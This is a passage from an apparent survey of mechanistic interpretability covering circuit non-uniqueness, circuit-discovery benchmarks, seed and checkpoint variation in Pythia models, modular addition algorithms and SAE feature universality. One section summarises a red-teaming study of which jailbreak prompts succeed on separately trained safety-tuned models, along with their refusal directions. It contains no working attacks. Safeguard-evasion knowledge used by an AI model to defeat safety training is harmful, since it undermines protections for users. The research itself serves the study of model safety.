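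Whether conflicting explanations matter depends on what they are used for. Either pair of neurons in the invented network is enough to predict its answers. But an engineer who wanted to stop the network from computing XOR, and who knew only about $h_1$ and $h_2$, would remove them and find the network's answers unchanged. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the explanations that fit the evidence instead of choosing one arbitrarily, which would at least have warned the engineer about the second pair.

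In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) examined ten interpretability papers and found none with a section on the assumptions under which its evidence would support its causal claims. The papers often reported a validation score, such as faithfulness, instead. Lin and Liu want authors to list their assumptions, test at least one, and explain how their conclusions would change if the assumptions were false.

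### Benchmarks for circuit discovery

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to contain circuits they had chosen in advance, including one for the Mary and John task, to test circuit-discovery methods on something larger than an XOR network. The training aligns chosen components with the steps of an algorithm and prevents the others from affecting the output, so the circuit that a search should find is known.

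The design also removes the redundancy that makes real networks hard to explain. Only the planted circuit can influence the answer, so no other component can act as a backup the way some heads do in GPT-2 small. A method could therefore do very well on this benchmark and still miss one of two parallel mechanisms in an ordinary language model.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) compares methods on four tasks and five models, with one track for finding circuits and another for finding variables, meaning quantities that the model represents during a task. The best methods for finding circuits were attribution methods, such as attribution patching, and methods that learn which components to keep. The best method for finding variables was distributed alignment search, which uses supervision to learn where a model stores a given variable. SAE latents did no better than neurons on the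 variable track.

A later competition on this benchmark, described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), scored circuits by their faithfulness over a range of sizes. Such scores can be used to compare how faithful different methods' circuits are without knowing the right circuit, so a high score doesn't mean the circuit is the only one that works.

Combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions worked particularly well. This is some evidence that stability helps find better circuits as well as more repeatable ones. In the variables track, nonlinear methods did substantially better than earlier ones. Since flexible transformations can find matches even in networks that can't do the task, it would be worth running these methods on such networks to see how much of the improvement remains.

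### From small networks to language models

It is hard to predict from the XOR experiments how many explanations a language model's behaviour would have. Larger networks had more explanations, but networks trained on several logic functions at once had fewer, at least up to four functions. Language models are much larger and do far more tasks, so the first effect would raise the number of explanations and the second would lower it.

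Méloux and colleagues also tested a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its final part. Combining any of these with the complete first part gives a valid circuit for the whole network, so the whole network has at least that many. But the final part was about as small as the XOR network, so this is only modest evidence about larger networks.

Evidence from language models is more useful. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) examines language models from three families on natural-language questions. For each group of neurons that an analyst might report as the explanation, it tests every subset. Alternative explanations were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. The search covers only neurons in the reported group, so it could miss alternatives elsewhere in the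 model.

Redundant mechanisms also occur in larger models. Makou and colleagues cite earlier work on Llama 2 7B that found several pathways writing the answer in parallel during step-by-step reasoning. This fits their view that circuits differ because of redundancy, and that stricter criteria would reveal this redundancy but not remove it.

Results on synthetic data may not hold for language models either. TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of the known features in Korznikov and colleagues' easiest synthetic test, but on Gemma-2-2B, restricted TopK SAEs were competitive with fully trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues infer that TopK succeeded on the synthetic data only because the data was simple. The comparison can't establish that, because the standard tests might miss a real difference between the restricted and fully trained SAEs. A language model with planted features would be a better test,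 because researchers could check directly which of those features each SAE had found.

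## Comparing models trained from different seeds and at different checkpoints

Two language models trained on the same text from different seeds may solve a task in different ways, so a circuit found in only one of them can still be correct. If a mechanism appears in nine training runs out of ten, a researcher has reason to expect it in the next run too. Repeated analyses of a single model can't justify that expectation.

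Circuits from separately trained models are harder to compare than two circuits from one model because parts with the same number don't necessarily correspond. The third attention head in layer 5 of one model has no special relation to the third head in layer 5 of another. Researchers therefore have to match parts by what they do, and whether two circuits match can depend on how researchers describe what the parts do. Circuits also vary with the sample of prompts, so low overlap between two models' circuits is evidence of a difference only if circuits found in one model with different prompt samples overlap more.

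### Circuits at successive checkpoints

Checkpoints from one training run are easier to compare, since every head keeps its place in the network. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, used the Pythia models, which have 154 public checkpoints each, covering 300 billion tokens of training. In models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, they ran EAP-IG at each checkpoint and looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. They then scored the heads in the circuits for IOI and Greater-Than on four known behaviours:

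- Induction heads continue repeated sequences. If B followed A earlier in the text, they make B more likely after the next A.
- Successor heads raise the probability of the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday".
- Name mover heads copy the right name to the output in IOI.
- Copy suppression heads lower the probability of a repeated word that the model already strongly predicts.

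Most models developed induction heads soon after 2 billion training tokens, whatever their size. Name mover heads appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, at about the time the models learned IOI or just before. Later in training, some heads weakened or stopped performing their function, but performance on the task held up. Tigges and colleagues report that the overall IOI algorithm stayed the same as other heads took over, and that it was similar in small and large models, although larger models had larger circuits.

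The algorithm in this comparison is a sequence of head types that researchers had already found in GPT-2 small. Models are more likely to agree at that level than in the details. In GPT-2 small, copy suppression heads worked against the correct name, but in Pythia they suppressed the wrong name and so helped. The two models therefore agree if we compare their lists of head types, but not if we compare each head's effect on the logit difference.

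Some of the turnover among heads may also come from the search, which used only 70 IOI prompts. Repeating the search with resampled prompts at two neighbouring checkpoints would show how much of the change happened in the model.

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, found a similar handover by disabling attention heads. They studied how Pythia models separate the senses of an ambiguous word, as in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In Pythia-14M, two of the 24 heads, both in layer 3, came to attend from "lamb" to the word before it as the model got better at telling the senses apart. Disabling one of them did more harm early in training, and disabling the other did more harm later. Analysts studying different checkpoints could therefore correctly identify different heads as the more important one.

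### Nine more runs of a small model

Rivière and Trott repeated the attention measurements on nine other training runs of Pythia-14M. In every run, the largest change in attention came between steps 1,000 and 2,000 (about 2 to 4 billion tokens). But the head that attended most strongly to the disambiguating word was in layer 3 in about half the runs and in layer 4 in the rest. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) had reported equally regular timing for heads that attend to the previous token.

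The timing therefore seems typical of this kind of training, while the layer varies from run to run. The head is in layer 3 in the main Pythia-14M model, but not in about half of the others. In nearly all of the models, a head in layer 3 or 4 learns to attend to the modifier after about 2 billion tokens, though this more general description is less useful to someone who wants to edit a particular model.

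The extra runs provide evidence only about attention, because Rivière and Trott didn't switch heads off outside the main models. The heads may also do something simpler than separating word senses. When the text read "friendly sort of lamb", one of the two layer 3 heads attended mostly to "of", the word just before "lamb". That head is probably closer to an ordinary previous-token head, which would make it less surprising that it reappears under other seeds.

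Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, compare models without matching their heads. They trained a model with 3 million parameters and 16 attention heads from four seeds, which varied both the starting weights and the order of the data. For each head, they made small changes to its weights and measured whether the changes that hurt the model overall also made a given token less likely. This gives each token 16 numbers, one per head, and tokens with similar numbers appear close together on a two-dimensional map.

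The four maps looked very similar. Word endings, numbers and repeated sequences appeared in similar positions on each map, and the maps developed similarly during training. However, the comparison is mainly visual. In the model studied most closely, a single direction accounted for 95% of the variation at the end of training, and it mostly reflected a token's average over all 16 heads. The maps could therefore look alike even if functions were distributed differently among the heads. A numerical similarity measure that excluded this average would be a stricter test.

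### How far apart separate runs end up

Two models that give different answers to the same prompt can't have processed it identically, so differences in behaviour put a lower limit on how much their mechanisms differ. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues trained Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine new seeds per size, for a total of 50 runs including the five original models. The seed sets both the starting weights and how the training documents are shuffled and packed together, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

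Accuracy was generally similar across seeds, except in two runs at 410 million parameters, both of which had sudden spikes in training loss. But models with similar accuracy often chose different answers. Cohen's kappa between seeds peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then fell to near 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. For questions with four equally common answers, a kappa of 0.5 means two models agree on about 62% of them.

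van der Wal and colleagues also trained probes for linguistic properties such as parts of speech, and found similar trends across seeds in how much information the probes could extract. They measured the angle between probes from consecutive checkpoints as well, and it followed a consistent course. These results show that the runs acquire linguistic information at a similar pace, but two models could do that and still store it in unrelated directions.

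Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the full probabilities that five of the seeds assign to the next token. For two models with probabilities $p(s)$ and $q(s)$ for each token $s$, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_s p(s)\ln\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}$$

It is 0 if the models give identical probabilities and grows as they differ more. Averaged over contexts, it went through four phases:

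| Training steps | Difference between seeds | What the models are learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Almost constant | Little, as all tokens remain about equally likely |
| 16 to 256 | Falls sharply | How common each token is |
| 256 to 2,000 | Rises sharply | To use the context |
| After 2,000 | Falls slowly in larger models | To refine predictions, with induction heads in place |

The models improved steadily throughout, even while their predictions were becoming less similar. To see how this can happen, suppose the true probabilities of four possible next words are 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. Two untrained models give each word 0.25, so their predictions are identical, and the true distribution has a KL divergence of 0.19 from each. After some training, one model gives 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and the other gives 0.3, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1. The true distribution's divergence from each model falls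 to 0.03, but the divergence between the models rises from 0 to 0.10.

The smallest models hardly converged again after the third phase. By the end of training, models with different seeds made fairly similar predictions for frequent tokens and function words such as "the", but their predictions for infrequent tokens differed more than at the start. Standard circuit tasks use common names, years and verbs, so findings from them may carry over between models better than findings about rare words.

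### Same-seed runs and jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a safety-trained model answer a request it would normally refuse. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, tested whether the same jailbreaks work on separately trained models. They took 1-billion-parameter models, each pretrained on one of 25 text collections, with three seeds per collection. They then safety-trained two copies of each model on the same examples in different orders, which made 150 models.

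Each model responded 20 times to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts. The researchers calculated how often each model answered each prompt instead of refusing, then correlated these rates between pairs of models. With only 20 responses per prompt, sampling noise keeps even identical models from correlating perfectly, so the researchers divided each correlation by the reliability of the measurements. For example, models sharing one pretraining run on the main text collection had a raw correlation of 0.930 and a reliability of about 0.945, which gives a corrected correlation of 0.984.

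| What the two models share | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| Pretraining seed and text, but separate runs | 0.844 |
| Text only | 0.811 |
| Neither the run nor the text | 0.779 |

The second row comes from the main text collection alone, where the first and third figures were 0.985 and 0.814. Changing the pretraining run altered which jailbreaks worked far more than also changing the text did. Of 91 attack templates, the same one was most effective for both models in 67% of pairs that shared a pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs from separate runs on the same text. The text had more effect on the overall jailbreak success rate, accounting for about 49% of the variation between models, compared with 32% for the pretraining run.

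The automated judge often mistook refusals for answers, so its errors might have caused some of the gap between pairs from the same run and pairs from separate runs. To check, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 responses from four models by hand. Without the correction for noise, the gap was 0.156 with their labels and 0.203 with the judge's. The human labels support a real difference, though its size is less certain.

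The second row of the table is the most surprising, because those models had the same starting weights, data order and training settings. The runs still differed because computers round numbers, which makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. In standard 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 afterward gives 0, while subtracting it before adding the 1 gives 1. Graphics processors split a long sum into parts, and the order they combine them in can vary from run to run.

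Chang and colleagues compared such runs step by step. After one step, at least 93 of the 99 blocks of weights differed, by about 2.5 parts per million overall. By step 100, the difference was about 2%. In a full rerun, the final weights were 94% as far from the original model's weights as the weights from a run with a different seed were. One suspected cause is that calculating gradients for the attention heads involves adding numbers in an order that can vary, but the test didn't isolate this.

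Further reruns combined the starting weights of one run with the data order of another. Models that shared only the starting weights had a correlation of 0.822, as did models that shared only the data order. Models that shared neither had a correlation of 0.823. The similarity within a pretraining run therefore comes from sharing the trained weights, and the seed contributes very little.

Rounding differences hardly matter when someone reruns a circuit search on fixed weights, but they grow during pretraining because each step builds on the last. If a developer publishes a model's code, data and seed but not its weights, others therefore can't check a circuit found in it. They could train a similar model to learn whether the circuit is typical, but failing to find it there wouldn't refute the original claim.

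The same study shows that two models can have much in common even when their internal directions differ. Earlier researchers had found that a model's tendency to refuse depends heavily on one direction in its activations. Chang and colleagues found such a direction in each of 12 models. Directions from different pretraining runs were almost perpendicular, and removing one run's direction from another run's model hardly affected refusals. After a rotation aligned the two models' activations, the transferred direction had a substantial effect in 11 of the 12 models.

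Comparing the raw vectors would have missed this similarity. But the similarity is weaker evidence of a common mechanism than it seems, because about half the data used to fit the rotation came from formatting tokens that appear in every prompt. Leaving out those tokens made the alignment much worse for a third of the models. The two runs may be more alike in how they handle the chat format than in how they recognize harmful requests.

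### Modular addition under two seeds

When a task has exact answers, researchers can work out the whole algorithm a network uses and see which differences between networks disappear under a better description. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a small transformer trained on modular addition, where sums wrap around like hours on a clock, so that with 12 numbers, 8 + 7 = 3.

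The network can place each number $a$ on a circle at an angle of $30° \times a$. The number 8 is then at 240° and 7 at 210°. The angles add up to 450°, one full turn plus 90°, which is the position of 3. The network stores an angle as its cosine and sine, and adds two angles $\alpha$ and $\beta$ with the identities

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta, \qquad \sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

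For 8 and 7, the cosine of the summed angle is (−0.5)(−0.866) − (−0.866)(−0.5) = 0 and the sine is (−0.866)(−0.866) + (−0.5)(−0.5) = 1, so the angle is 90°. Each possible answer $c$ gets the score $\cos(\alpha+\beta-30°c)$, which is 1 for 3, about 0.87 for 2 and 4, and −1 for 9.

Suppose a second seed leads to a network that puts each number $a$ at $150° \times a$ instead. Now 8 is at 120° and 7 at 330°. They again add up to 450°, or 90°, and 3 is at 90° too. The calculation is the same, but over the 12 numbers, a neuron that follows $\cos(30°a)$ has a correlation of exactly 0 with one that follows $\cos(150°a)$. Matching neurons by their activity would therefore suggest that the networks have nothing in common.

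The two arrangements differ only in their labels. Since $150° \times a = 30° \times 5a$, multiplying every number by 5 turns the second arrangement into the first, and the correlation becomes 1. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied adds modulo 113, where there are 56 arrangements of this kind. It used five of them together, because a single arrangement gives neighbouring answers almost the same score. There are about 3.8 million ways to choose five, so networks trained from two different seeds are unlikely to use the same set, but they can still run the same algorithm.

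Relabelling can't remove every difference. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that some networks average the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. For 8 and 7, the average lies at 225°, and doubling that gives 450°, which again points to 3. But the average lies inside the circle, and it moves closer to the centre as the points get farther apart. In a simple version of this "pizza" algorithm, the score for the right answer therefore falls as the points get farther apart, from 0.97 for 8 + 7 to 0.26 for 8 + 3. The "clock" algorithm, which adds the angles, gives 1 for both.

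The two algorithms would therefore produce different levels of confidence, so researchers can test which one a network uses. Zhong and colleagues found that small changes to the settings or starting weights could make a network learn a different algorithm, and that some networks ran several versions in parallel. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the apparently different solutions share a more abstract algorithm. In this algorithm, each group of neurons narrows down the possible answers in its own way, and the network combines the groups' outputs until one answer stands out.

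These accounts are compatible. The abstract description covers how any of these networks reaches the right answer, but two networks that fit it can still differ in which sums they answer with the least confidence.

### Group composition

Modular addition is the simplest case of a group operation, a rule for combining two elements of a set, such as doing one card shuffle after another. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks on several groups. They concluded that the networks turn each element into matrices, multiply the matrices and compare the result with each possible answer. A group can have several suitable sets of matrices. Networks trained from different seeds used different sets and learned them in different orders, but the sets always came from the same mathematically defined family.

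*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) studied networks trained on shuffles of five or six items and reached a different conclusion. It found that neurons sorted the shuffles into classes, much as one could sort them by where a particular item ends up. Lan and colleagues cite this disagreement in arguing for a public audit platform.

Card shuffles show how both descriptions can be partly right. One can write a shuffle of five cards as a five-by-five table of zeros and ones, in which each 1 records where a card goes. Multiplying two such tables is the same calculation as following each card through both shuffles. The networks' calculations are more complicated, but Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that partly reconciles the two explanations.

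They also tested their explanation on each trained network separately by turning it into a proof of the network's minimum accuracy. For shuffles of five items, the proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. This is a much stronger test than finding a similar pattern in several seeds, because the explanation has to account for each network's weights. For the other 55%, the explanation was either incomplete or too imprecise to guarantee 95% accuracy, so the result doesn't establish that every seed leads to the same mechanism.

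### Features shared between language models

Analyses that don't use SAEs can also depend on the language model's seed. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared neurons across five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds. They correlated the neurons' activity over 100 million tokens and found that only 1% to 5% of neurons had close counterparts in the other models. Many of these had clear roles, such as responding to a particular letter or to a token's position in the text.

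This figure is low, but modular addition shows how strict such a test can be. Two networks could contain the same features in different mixtures of neurons, and a neuron-by-neuron comparison would then find few matches. The result is good evidence that a description of one neuron usually won't transfer to another model, but weaker evidence about whether the models share features.

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models*, used a test that allows for rotations. They trained SAEs on different language models, paired latents that were active on the same tokens, and compared the relations between latents in one SAE with those in the other. For example, if the latents for "dog" and "cat" have similar directions in one model, their counterparts should have similar directions in the other. Rotation doesn't change these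 relations, so the two models don't need to use the same coordinates.

Relations among the paired latents were considerably more similar across models than relations among randomly paired ones, especially in the middle layers. But the comparison started from latents that already had plausible counterparts, so it can't show that the models share most of their features. Some of the similarity may also come from the text, since even an SAE trained on a random network can learn latents for particular words. Because each model had its own SAE, a missing match could come from a difference between the models or from the SAE training.

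Separating those causes requires several SAEs on each of several models. In *PhysSAE*, Patil, R A and Honnavar (2026) used this design on networks trained to solve equations from physics, such as the heat equation. For each of six problems, they trained three networks and then three SAEs on each network, for 54 SAEs in all.

SAEs on the same network had very different dictionaries. After one-to-one matching, the average cosine was between 0.33 and 0.37, and fewer than 2% of latents exceeded 0.7. This agreement was only a little better than chance, since in the 128-dimensional space of these activations, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.27 with the closest of 512 others. One likely reason is weak sparsity, as with Lim and colleagues' least sparse SAEs. The SAEs used an average of 77 to 141 active latents to describe each 128-dimensional activation.

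Patil and colleagues argue that the latents' effects were stable although their directions varied. They removed the latent most closely related to a physical quantity and measured the fraction of points in space and time that contained 80% of the resulting change in the network's output. For the heat equation, this fraction averaged 16.5%, compared with 70% when they removed PCA directions instead. They report that the fractions varied little between networks for four of the six problems, and conclude that the localized effects are a property of the network rather than of one SAE's dictionary.

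The experiment doesn't establish this. The researchers compared the effects across network seeds but the dictionaries across SAE seeds. They report that the variation between networks is below 0.05, but the table they cite gives only standard deviations of 0.11 to 0.33, which also include differences between physical quantities. By the table's definition, the chosen latents had more localized effects than similarly active control latents in only two of the six problems.

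A researcher could test this directly with the 54 SAEs. For one fixed network, they could select the latent closest to a given physical quantity in each of its three SAEs, remove it, and compare the resulting changes point by point. Similar changes from dissimilar decoder vectors would support the claim. Affecting a similar fraction of the points would not be enough, because two latents can each affect 16.5% of the points without affecting the same ones.
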